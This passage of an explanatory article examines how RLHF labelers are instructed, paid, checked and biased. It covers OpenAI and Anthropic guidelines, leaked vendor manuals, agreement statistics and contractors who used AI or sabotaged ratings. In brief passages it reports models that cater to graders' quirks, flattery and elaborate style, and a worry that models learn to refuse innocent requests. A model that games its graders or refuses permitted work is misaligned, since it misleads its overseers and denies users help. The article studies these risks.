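The gap between $15 and $50 an hour matters to anyone trying to catch up with the large developers. Lambert put a smaller vendor contract at around $500,000. Before the vendor takes its share, that would pay for about 33,000 hours of labeling at $15 an hour, but only 10,000 at $50. A team the size of InstructGPT's, working full time, would use up 10,000 hours in a little over six weeks.

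## What do labelers get told to prefer?

OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labelers written guidelines on what counts as a better answer. The appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* contains a long extract from the version that labelers used in the final evaluations.

### Helpful, truthful and harmless

OpenAI asked labelers to read a user's request and several answers to it, and to judge the answers on three criteria.

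A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. Labelers were supposed to favor clear language and replies to the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded. They were supposed to mark down rambling, repetition of the question and American assumptions, such as taking "football" to mean the American game. Asking for clarification counted as helpful if the request was too confusing to answer, but inventing context usually did not. For example, a polite reply to a real email shouldn't claim that the user is busy this week, but a letter to Socrates can include made-up circumstances.

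A truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A truthful summary adds nothing to the source text. A truthful answer also corrects a user's false assumption. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reply that she didn't, rather than "It's not totally clear."

A harmless answer causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. Bad practical advice, abuse and the promotion of crime all count as harm. Sexual or violent content counts only if the user didn't ask for it.

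These criteria can conflict, so OpenAI added a rule for trading them off. For most tasks, labelers should rank the more truthful and harmless answer above the more helpful one. They should do the opposite only when all of the following are true:

1. One answer is much more helpful than the other.
2. That answer is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task is not in a high-stakes area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

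If two answers are about equally helpful but have different faults, labelers should give the lower ranking to the one more likely to hurt the user, or mark a tie if they can't tell. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that labelers ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

### One request through the rule

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt. Answer A gives clear steps: blot the stain, rinse it in cold water, soak it for half an hour in dish soap and hydrogen peroxide, then wash the shirt. It ends by promising that the stain will always come out. Answer B says only that red wine can be hard to remove and results vary, which is accurate but nearly useless.

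The labeler should rank A higher. A contains a false promise, so B would rank higher by default, but A is much more helpful, the promise is a small exaggeration, and laundry is not a high-stakes matter.

Now suppose the user asks about a rash instead. Answer A clearly explains how to treat it with a pharmacy cream and promises that it will always clear up within a week. Answer B only points out that rashes have many causes. Answer A exaggerates about as much as in the previous example, but B is the preferred answer because this is medical advice.

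Finally, suppose that A in the shirt example recommends soaking the shirt in a mixture of bleach and vinegar. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, so A is much more harmful than B and should lose.

| Request, and the fault in answer A | A much more helpful? | A's fault only slight? | Low stakes? | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine stain, false promise | Yes | Yes | Yes | A |
| Rash, false promise | Yes | Yes | No | B |
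| Wine stain, bleach and vinegar | It looks so | No | Yes | B |

A labeler who doesn't know that mixing bleach and vinegar is dangerous will pick A in the last case and believe they are following the guidelines. OpenAI also set no thresholds for "much" and "slightly". The results of applying the rule therefore depend on what the labeler knows and where they draw those lines.

### Why OpenAI reversed its priorities

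When OpenAI collected the training data, it told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. A labeler with that priority would probably choose answer A for the rash as well as for the shirt, and the reward model would learn to score confident medical advice above a cautious reply. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the switch in both the body and the appendix of their paper, and explain that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about".

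The researchers didn't train on those priorities because they would have had to teach the model to refuse some requests, and they had not worked out how. The acceptable level of risk depends on the application. For example, toxic text is harmful coming from a public chatbot but useful to a customer building a toxicity filter. The researchers thought customers would probably need to be able to adjust what the model refuses, and they worried that it might also learn to refuse innocent requests.

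Because of this choice, the models usually did what the user asked, even when that could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps their models' greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Labelers strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even under the stricter evaluation priorities. The most likely reason is that the criteria seldom conflict in everyday requests, so their order matters for only a small share of prompts. The paper doesn't report training a second model with the opposite priority, so outsiders can't tell how much safer or less useful it would have been.

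### What the guidelines left to the chat room

Researchers amended the guidelines during the project as they better understood what they wanted to measure, and when labelers found the instructions confusing or inconsistent. At first the researchers asked labelers whether each answer was potentially harmful. They dropped this question because labelers had to speculate too much about how a stranger would use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant or denigrated a protected class. Someone who read only the final guidelines wouldn't learn that researchers had tried the broader question and dropped it.

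Some mistakes remained after the revisions. OpenAI wrote separate instructions for a test in which the model continued rude or offensive sentences, and the paper reproduces them in full. The instructions set a scale of 0 to 2 for how naturally the text continues, then describe scores of 1, 4 and 7, and later give 2 as the score for a plausible continuation. The right scale isn't clear from the text alone. Presumably the form on the screen made it clear, or someone asked in the researchers' chat room.

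All 19 labelers who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they should do, and 11 agreed strongly. Yet labelers made the same choice only about 73% of the time. Some disagreement is normal when two answers are both good, but people can also find a rule clear and still apply it differently.

A sensible instruction can also have an effect that nobody notices until the model has learned from it. OpenAI told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the instruction was partly responsible, because labelers may have rewarded hedging and the reward model learned to do the same.

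OpenAI withheld the text of its guidelines. A rival with the finished version would have benefited from the corrections OpenAI had already made, but much of the skill was in revising the guidelines. The rival would still have had to read its own model's answers and notice when a reasonable instruction was producing a bad habit.

### Anthropic left more to its workers

Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, for two reasons. They wanted to test their training methods, not define these words. They also thought human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalize, and a detailed rulebook would have lost some of that advantage.

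Anthropic split helpfulness and harm into separate tasks, so its workers didn't need a rule for weighing one against the other. In one task, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and chose the more harmful answer.

The instructions were more detailed than the team's summary suggests. A pop-up window showed the basic task, and for the helpfulness task it linked to a longer page with worked examples. In one example, a user asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. Anthropic called a reply of $317 "terrible", because the model had no access to prices. Replying that it couldn't search the internet was good, and adding that such tickets probably cost a few hundred dollars was better. In another example, Anthropic warned against replies in which the model claims to have a son and a farm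 full of pets. Researchers also posted guidance on Slack every day and discussed difficult cases with a group of around 30 regular workers.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, combined a document with a chat room, but it didn't rank the criteria for its workers or require them to agree with its researchers.

With this approach, agreement between researchers and workers was poor. Workers often preferred answers with broken links, even though the longer instructions told them to treat any web link with great suspicion. Perhaps many of them never opened the longer instructions, or found checking links too slow. If so, another line in the guidelines might not have helped.

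Splitting the task into helpfulness and harm also caused trouble later, because a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting choices about harm, and vice versa. Training on a mixture solved most of this. But workers on the harm task always continued the conversation from the worse answer, so the data contained plenty of bad behavior and less of the good behavior the model should have learned. Bai and colleagues recommend that other developers ask people to choose the better answer instead.

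Neither company tested its approach against the other's, so the lower agreement at Anthropic could have come from lighter instructions, lighter screening of workers or harder comparisons. Still, Anthropic trained a useful assistant in 2022 without a written rule for settling conflicts between criteria.

### Ratings, rankings and ties

The form that labelers fill in also affects what they tell the developer. OpenAI's labelers first judged each answer separately, rating its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or expressed an opinion. On the next screen they ranked all the answers to the prompt, usually four to nine of them. OpenAI used the ratings and yes-or-no answers to measure particular faults, and trained the reward model on the rankings, which can separate two answers that deserve the same rating.

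OpenAI's reward model had 33,207 training prompts, and a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Labelers would have produced 199,242 pairs by ranking four answers to every prompt, or 1,195,452 by ranking nine. The true number before OpenAI removed ties is between the two.

The upper figure is not far below the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2, but each pair carries less information on average. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the pair A and C adds nothing new. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and 19 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any one of them. A ranking of nine therefore contains no more information than about 19 separate choices, although it yields 36 pairs. This makes pair counts a poor way to compare different developers' data.

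OpenAI encouraged labelers to mark ties between answers of similar quality, and dropped the tied pairs from the reward model's training data. If a labeler sorts nine answers into three tied groups of three, nine of the 36 pairs are ties and 27 remain. Dropping ties loses some data, but it avoids training on differences that labelers had to invent.

Anthropic's workers compared two answers on a scale that ran from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Lambert describes it as an eight-point scale and points out that an even number of points leaves no room for a tie. But Anthropic told its workers to press one of the middle buttons when the answers were equally good or bad, and it later discarded the weakest preferences. A rival that copied the screen without knowing this would have trained on preferences that Anthropic left out.

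During the last phase of collection, Anthropic also let its Upwork workers edit one of the two answers, and it recorded the edited version as better than the original. These pairs make up less than 10% of the data from that phase. Meta used a similar idea for Llama 3 two years later.

Anthropic and OpenAI also differed in who wrote the requests. Anthropic's workers judged answers to their own messages, so they knew what they wanted. OpenAI's labelers mostly judged answers to strangers' requests, so they had to guess what the writer wanted, and they skipped requests that were too unclear. Guessing is a disadvantage, but Lambert mentions a concern, inspired by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, that people who judge answers to their own prompts may reward a model for agreeing with them.

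Lambert calls the design of these screens more of an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes affect labelers' choices. Ouyang and colleagues likewise wanted more research on the effects of different instructions and screens. A developer can copy a screen from a published picture but would still have little basis for predicting what a change will do.

### Instructions that leaked, and others that companies published

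In 2025, outsiders saw several sets of newer instructions, mostly because data vendors were careless. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Scale AI managed work for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Business Insider reviewed 85 of these documents, which totaled thousands of pages and included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects.

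Business Insider's *Is your chatbot judging you?* (2025) reported, based on leaked documents, that contractors on Google and Meta projects had to flag "preachy" replies and sometimes rewrite them. The companies hoped friendlier chatbots would keep people using them longer. OpenAI's 2022 criteria (helpful, truthful and harmless) would not reliably have caught preachy replies, because a reply can meet all three and still lecture the user. OpenAI's Project Lily reviewers are also judging tone.

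Surge AI, another large data vendor, had left a set of safety guidelines online. According to Futurism, the magazine Inc. found the guidelines, which covered medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence, and which Surge had last updated in July 2024. Surge took them down after Inc. got in touch, and said the document was several years old and only for internal research. A company can update an old document, but a revision one year earlier makes that explanation less convincing. It is unclear which labelers used these guidelines, and on whose models.

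Surge also left a spreadsheet in an open Google Drive folder. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that it listed the sites workers should use or avoid while helping to improve Claude's answers. They could use Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, but not The New York Times or Reddit. Anthropic said that Surge had made the list without Anthropic's involvement, according to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*. Surge declined to comment on that point. Anthropic had reasons to distance itself from the list, but if its account is accurate, even the developer didn't know all the guidance its labelers were given.

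The longest leaked document is Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters obtained. Its more than 200 pages cover what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behavior when they build and train its AI products. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the Reuters report that these rules had let chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children and give false medical information. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it was revising the guidelines, according to Marketing AI Institute's *Meta’s AI Policy Just Crossed a Line*.

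Willison was appalled by the content, but he also regretted that such documents stay secret, because they are some of the best descriptions of how chatbots should behave. A competitor would have learned less from Meta's document than its length suggests, because much of it seems to record which risks Meta was willing to take, and every company has to decide that for itself.

Vendors also publish samples. In Mercor's undated *Example RLHF guidelines*, labelers write a prompt in their area of expertise and rank the answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. This is close to the order OpenAI used for InstructGPT's training data, and closer than OpenAI's rules for the final evaluations were. Mercor defines each criterion in a sentence and makes no exception for high-stakes topics. It asks labelers to explain their rankings in writing, including any trade-offs, and promises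 regular check-ins over a two-month project. The buyer and vendor would probably work out difficult cases in those check-ins.

OpenAI has become more open about how its models should behave. In February 2023 it published guidelines for ChatGPT on sensitive topics, which Kopytoff (2023) summarized for Fortune in *'I can't answer that'*. ChatGPT should decline requests for pornography, and on subjects like racism it should describe people's viewpoints without judging one group as good or bad. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a much broader public statement of intended behavior. OpenAI settles conflicts between its goals with a "chain of command", which ranks instructions by who gave them. The goals include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm, a goal the InstructGPT extract doesn't mention.

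In both the February and October 2025 editions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI cautioned that the public version might not include every detail and that its released models did not yet fully follow it. Outsiders can learn a good deal about OpenAI's priorities from the document. But it describes the behavior OpenAI wants, and labelers often have to choose between two answers that both fall short of that.

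### Whose judgment do labelers provide?

Developers rarely explain what they think a labeler's judgment is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles, which differ most clearly in what a researcher should do after disagreeing with a labeler.

- **Extension.** Labelers apply the researchers' own preferences to cases the researchers have no time to judge. A researcher who disagrees can simply overrule them. The developer should hire people who tend to agree with its staff, and can ask them which answer best fits company policy.
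- **Evidence.** Labelers know something that the researchers don't, so a disagreement is a reason for the researchers to reconsider. If the question is factual, the developer needs people with the relevant knowledge. If it is about what the public finds offensive, the developer needs a representative sample and should record how opinion divides, not just the majority view.
- **Authority.** Labelers are a representative group with a right to decide, like a small legislature, and the developer has agreed to accept their decisions. Researchers should then follow the result within reasonable limits, even if they think it is wrong.

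Coyne classifies InstructGPT under the extension model, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and chose labelers partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. He classifies Anthropic under the evidence model, because it relied on the "wisdom of the crowd" and didn't select workers by agreement. Neither company fits the authority model, since neither recruited a representative sample of the public. Coyne finds that model in academic proposals, such as one in which a developer chooses which groups of labelers should decide a question and in what proportions.

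Neither company was consistent. OpenAI asked candidate labelers which cultural groups they could recognize offensive speech about, which makes more sense if labelers know things that researchers don't. Anthropic's researchers wanted workers' judgments to be independent, but discussed difficult cases with them on Slack and so mixed in their own views. Anthropic's worked examples, which Coyne doesn't discuss, weaken his classification further, because the researchers told workers what to choose by calling the $317 answer terrible.

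InstructGPT also doesn't fit neatly into the idea that labelers extend the researchers' preferences. Its training instructions told labelers to put helpfulness first, although the researchers cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness, so labelers who followed the instructions weren't quite extending the researchers' preferences. In borderline cases, labelers were asked which answer they would like to receive themselves, which depends on their own taste.

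Coyne argues that vague instructions lead to inconsistent data. A labeler told to make answers "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own opinion or the standards of their community. He suggests this may partly explain why labelers often disagree. The idea is plausible, but he doesn't test it, and the InstructGPT labelers who answered the survey didn't find their instructions unclear.

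He recommends splitting the judgment into parts and deciding whose opinion should count for each. For the question about the rash, a developer could ask a pharmacist whether the advice is correct and ordinary users whether it is easy to follow, and decide for itself whether the model should give medical advice at all. That would require several people to look at each prompt. To save money, OpenAI collected only one person's label for most of its InstructGPT comparisons.

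## How are labels checked, and how noisy are they?

Preference data usually has no answer key. Developers can't look up which of two decent wedding toasts is better, for example, so they usually give the same comparison to two people and see whether they choose the same answer. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which they do. Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the 73% that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT's labelers is a little less than halfway from guessing to perfect agreement.

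### From agreement to reliability

Suppose every comparison has one answer that most people would pick, and each labeler independently picks it with probability p. Two labelers agree when both pick it, which has probability p², or when both miss it, which has probability (1 − p)². So

agreement = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

If two labelers agree 73% of the time, each picks the majority answer with a probability p of about 0.84, or about five times in six. The agreement rate is lower than p because either labeler can pick the minority answer. Anthropic's 2022 figure of 63% agreement implies a p of about 0.76.

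Anthropic's number needs correcting because the formula assumes two equally reliable groups, and the company compared its workers with its own researchers. If the researchers picked the majority answer 84% of the time, the workers would have picked it about 69% of the time.

OpenAI's summarization project allows a rough test of the formula. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that, when several people had labeled the same comparison, one labeler matched the researchers 72% of the time and the majority choice of three labelers matched them 77% of the time. At 72% agreement, p is about 0.83, so the formula predicts that a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time and match a researcher about 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%.

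Agreement rose from 72% with one labeler to 77% with a majority of three, which suggests that most of the disputed comparisons had an answer that people leaned toward. Agreement would also be 72% if everyone agreed on 44% of comparisons and chose at random on the other 56%. But then asking three labelers would be no better than asking one, because the majority of three random votes is also random. Difficulty still varied a lot. Agreement with researchers ranged from about 65%, for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the best labelers on the easiest.

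Agreement also depends on how good the answers are. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean speakers scored model answers from 1 to 5. Two people scored each answer, and they gave the same score 52.2% of the time. They agreed most about the worst answers and least about the best. A developer whose model is improving should therefore expect agreement to fall even if the labelers are just as careful.

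The formula's weakest assumption is that people make mistakes independently. If two labelers believe the same confidently stated falsehood, they agree, and their shared mistake raises the formula's estimate of reliability.

### The published rates compared

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers sent Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons, and Scale's labelers picked the best of four texts. Guessing gives 25% agreement on a four-way choice, so the last column of the table shows where each agreement rate falls between 25% and perfect agreement.

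| Project | Who agreed with whom | Choice | Agreement | Distance from guessing to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2019, positive-sounding text | Researchers and labelers | Best of four | 38% | 17% |
| OpenAI 2019, summaries | Researchers and labelers | Best of four | 46% | 28% |
| OpenAI 2019, both tasks | Researchers with each other | Best of four | About 60% | 47% |
| OpenAI 2020, summaries | Researchers and labelers | Better of two | 73–77% | 46–54% |
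| OpenAI 2020, summaries | Researchers with each other | Better of two | 73% | 46% |
| OpenAI 2020, summaries | Labelers with each other | Better of two | 72% | 44% |
| InstructGPT 2022 | Labelers with each other | Ranking | 72.6% | 45% |
| Anthropic 2022 | Researchers and workers | Better of two | 63% | 26% |

On summaries, the agreement of OpenAI's labelers with researchers rose from 28% to about half of the way to perfect agreement, while researchers agreed with each other about as often as before. Between the two measurements, OpenAI replaced a package of instructions with its own labeling website, paid training, office hours and video calls. This is probably the best public evidence that skill in managing labelers makes a measurable difference. The evidence is rough, because the choice format and the models also changed, and the 2020 team left out comparisons on which someone expressed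 no preference.

Anthropic's agreement rate is close to OpenAI's 2019 rate for summaries, but Anthropic's workers were judging open-ended conversations, which may be harder. The InstructGPT rate, from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, is the lower of two. The higher rate came from unscreened labelers whom OpenAI hired as a check.

The agreement rate also depends on what labelers are asked. In *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, student labelers agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% of the time on which was less harmful. A company could raise its overall rate just by asking labelers more questions about harm.

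### What each check catches

A hidden test question is an ordinary-looking item that researchers have already labeled. If its answer is clear, it catches labelers who are careless or have misunderstood the guidelines. An attention check tells labelers which button to press, so it catches only those who aren't reading. Repeating a question shows whether a labeler gives the same answer twice.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project in which people labeled tweets as offensive or not, in batches of 40. Each batch contained one attention check, two repeated questions and two tweets with obvious answers. The researchers threw out any batch with two or more of these five wrong, which removed 12% of their data. If every check had two possible answers, someone clicking at random would still pass about 19% of the time, so a filter like this works better over several batches from the same person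 than over one.

Some careless labelers pass such checks. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of harmful images, tried to catch people who might read just enough to pass and otherwise keep pressing "Not harmful". It flagged anyone who chose that answer more than 35 times, worked unusually fast or left almost no comments. A person reviewed the flagged work before rejecting any of it, because some mistakes on the test items were reasonable.

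Audits by reviewers catch problems that a test with fixed answers can't, including problems with the guidelines. For the safety dataset in *BeaverTails* (2023), a vendor managed 70 full-time labelers and inspected each batch before the researchers inspected it again. The vendor and the researchers kept disagreeing about what counted as a harmless reply to a harmful request. The researchers decided that their criteria were too simple and replaced them, and agreement in the quality tests rose by about 15%.

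OpenAI's summarization team used agreement mostly to teach labelers. Labelers trained on shared comparisons, and on some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept people who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After that, 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labelers and show them where they differed.

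The team also watched for drift, a gradual change in what labelers reward. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and human-written ones. Because the sources stayed the same, a shift in labelers' preference between them would have meant that the labelers had changed. The preference stayed about constant. A newcomer could easily copy this check, but would have to plan it before the first batch, since the baseline can't be added afterward.

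Paying several labelers per comparison reduces random mistakes, but it is expensive. If each labeler is right 83% of the time, 300 labels can cover either 300 comparisons with 83% accuracy or 100 comparisons, each decided by a majority of three labelers, with 92% accuracy. OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison.

Its attempts to clean the data support that choice. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them still improved the reward model, and leaving out the workers who agreed least didn't help. But the researchers used only high-confidence labels to choose between reward models. Careful filtering makes more sense there, because a wrong label in a test lowers a good model's score, while a training run can average out many small errors.

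In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a test set and filtered it much harder. Three PhD students labeled every item. The team dropped 23% of items because the written criteria were invalid, then 15% because the students' preferences conflicted. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the filtering removed more than a third of the items, including the comparisons on which careful people differ.

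### Thresholds from a recent project

Meta's *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of thresholds used in practice. It describes Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A vendor hired the labelers at $28 to $90 an hour.

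| Stage | Check | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training, ten tasks each | Attention tests, 9.4% of tasks | Remove anyone who fails two or more |
| Training, groups of 500 | The same tests | Hold the group back until it passes 85% |
| Training, groups of 500 | Auditors grade written reasons for choices | Hold the group back until 85% are medium or high quality |
| Main collection | Written reasons for 28% of choices | Remove anyone with two or more poor reasons, or who copies text or seems to use AI |

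In an attention test, only one of the four answers was related to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the answers might be the essay, a joke, a recipe and a message about booking a Mediterranean cruise.

These thresholds are less strict than they look. With 9.4% of tasks being attention tests, ten tasks include about one, so few people can have failed two during training unless the tests were unevenly spread. Someone clicking at random would fail three tests in four, so a group could reach 85% with a fifth of its members doing this if everyone else passed. The written reasons were probably a stronger check, because it is hard to invent a plausible reason for preferring an answer without reading it. But auditors have to read the reasons, which makes this one of the more expensive checks. In total the team removed more than 350 people.

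None of these checks compared one person's choices with another's. The researchers had asked people for their own opinions and told them to ignore what the company might want, so they could not treat an unusual choice as a mistake.

### Labelers who need more than the conversation

Even a careful labeler can be wrong when the screen doesn't show the information needed to judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. The researchers' company, Skywork AI, builds reward models from public preference data and has labelers check whether the existing choices are right. The researchers started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of public tests, then added comparisons that the same labelers had checked under three conditions.

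| What labelers had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus added attributes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and other models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

A language model had written the attributes, which were the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what users would want from a good answer, and a guideline for that particular comparison. Under the full procedure, labelers had to check facts with a search engine and have a model run any code. They could ask other chatbots for help but could not simply copy their verdicts, and they remained responsible for the final choice.

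Each condition used different comparisons, but the researchers checked beforehand that reward models trained on the three sets scored within 0.6 points of each other. The gain of 0.4 is within that range, so labelers who saw only the conversation may have added nothing. The gain of 3.2 is too large for differences between the sets to explain. In another experiment in the same paper, human checking produced a substantial gain of 2.3 points.

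The tests include questions with right and wrong answers in subjects like mathematics and programming, where search and running code should help most. The results are weaker evidence about matters of taste, such as which of two wedding toasts is better. The experiment also involved correcting old labels, which differs somewhat from collecting new ones. Still, a newcomer who recruited attentive people but didn't let them search or run code could have gained only 0.4 points for the money.

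### Mistakes that labelers share

Checks based on agreement work badly when most labelers share a bias. Suppose the longer answer is worse in 30 of 100 comparisons. Two labelers who always pick the longer answer agree every time, and both are wrong 30 times.

In his textbook, Lambert lists several biases of this kind. People tend to favor longer answers, certain kinds of formatting, and replies that flatter or agree with them, and the first words of an answer can decide the choice. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct during training than flattery. Few buyers would think to write a rule against flattery into their guidelines. He doesn't quantify any of these effects.

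OpenAI's summarization team measured the effect of length because its trained models wrote longer summaries than people had. Adjusting for length lowered labelers' preference for the models' summaries over the human-written ones by about 5 percentage points. Labelers still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time after the adjustment, so length explained part of the result but not most of it.

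Style has a larger effect on reward models. Liu and colleagues report results on RM-Bench, a public test that varies the style of right and wrong answers separately. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, which learned mainly from human labels, picked the right answer 92.2% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the model picked the right one 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Some of this bias may come from the language model it was built from, so the 44-point gap doesn't measure the labelers' bias alone.

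The 2019 OpenAI team warned about a related problem. If the same people train a model and then grade it, a high score shows that the model has learned to please those people, including by catering to their quirks. The team called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

Developers can look for shared bias in at least two ways, but both depend on someone suspecting the bias first. A developer can write hidden test questions in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more flattering, as RM-Bench does for reward models. Labelers can also write down what they think a summary means before they see the original post, as OpenAI's summarization labelers did. This exposed ambiguous summaries that would have seemed clear to anyone who had already read the post.

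### Inconsistent labelers

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't record a preference at all. They studied PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. They compared pairs of ratings that one person had given to nearly the same thing, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% were.

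Some of the gaps are very large. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The greeting is weaker evidence of noise than the reactor example, because PRISM participants scored several models' replies side by side, and a bland greeting may deserve different scores depending on the replies beside it.

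The researchers then removed the most inconsistent people from PluriHarms, which flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent people had been more lenient, rating prompts about 13 points lower on average than consistent people. Random errors should roughly cancel out across many labelers, but errors in one direction do not.

Part of this could be due to the scale. Someone who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, and people who give very high scores have less room to contradict themselves. Removing inconsistent people would then favor strict raters, whether or not they had thought harder. The study also looked at ratings rather than comparisons, and a person who can't decide between 50 and 80 may still reliably pick the worse of two replies.

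Flipped verdicts also don't show that the new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and OpenAI's summarization team found that dropping its weaker labelers did not improve one. Screening would be hard anyway, because age, politics and other personal characteristics barely predicted who was inconsistent, and inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

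### Is low agreement error or real disagreement?

OpenAI's researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% in cases they had discussed. This suggests that many disagreements arise because one person missed something or read it differently, though colleagues who talk may also just give way to each other. The BeaverTails team found that much of its disagreement came from bad criteria.

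Other disagreements seem to reflect real differences in preference. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the same five countries as their dataset. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations. The researchers had selected replies that expressed different values, such as traditional and secular ones. Choices varied widely within each country. A developer who treated the minority's choices as errors would be discarding accurate data about what those people wanted.

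Asking labelers the same question twice is the simplest way to tell whether their disagreements come from stable differences or unsteady judgment. If labelers match their own earlier choices 95% of the time but match each other only 70% of the time, they probably have stable views that differ, or read the guidelines differently. If they also match themselves only about 70% of the time, the disagreement probably comes from unsteady judgment. You can't distinguish these cases from the rate of agreement between labelers alone, and the InstructGPT and Anthropic papers don't report how often labelers agreed with themselves.

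The right response also depends on which of Coyne's roles the labelers have. A developer can overrule a labeler who misapplies company policy, but should keep a record of split opinion about what users like. The formula that turns scores into choices can represent a split opinion about two answers as a small score gap, but it can't show that one group loves an answer and another hates it.

### Labelers who use AI, or sabotage the work

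The dismissals at OpenAI's contractors in 2026 show how companies look for labelers who let a chatbot do their job. Cox obtained instructions for the contractors who review other contractors' work. The instructions call detection software such as GPTZero unreliable and tell reviewers not to use it, but to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." The clues include repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and finishing a task very quickly. Reviewers must not tell suspected labelers which clues they noticed, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

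Contractors also post examples in Slack and ask each other whether they look like AI, and one said the answer is usually yes. Mercor told Cox that it removes people once it has confirmed they used AI, but did not say what counts as confirmation. Reviewers working from a general impression will probably accuse some innocent people whose writing resembles AI's.

Most of these clues are in written comments, so a labeler who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks on it leaves no text to examine. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, flagged anyone who copied text from the labeling page and discarded those labels, but a labeler could still photograph the screen with a phone. Agreement rates don't reveal chatbot use either, because two people who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree more.

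It isn't clear how common this is. One contractor told Cox that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that AI help was rare among paid participants in online studies and came mostly from a small number of them. Both could be true, since a few percent of 10,000 contractors is several hundred people. The study also found that researchers routinely approved payment for the assisted work. In at least 61 cases, the task had explicitly banned AI.

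Skywork told its labelers to consult chatbots, which they used to check facts and code, but required them to make the final choice themselves. Its best results came under this procedure. OpenAI's contractors, by contrast, mainly judge tone and flattery, for which a chatbot's opinion is a poor substitute for a person's. But a ban on all AI tools also prevents labelers from using them to check facts.

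The contractor who admitted to Cox that they sabotaged the work doubted it mattered much, since hundreds of others were rating too. The fuller quotation in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* includes "It does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse."

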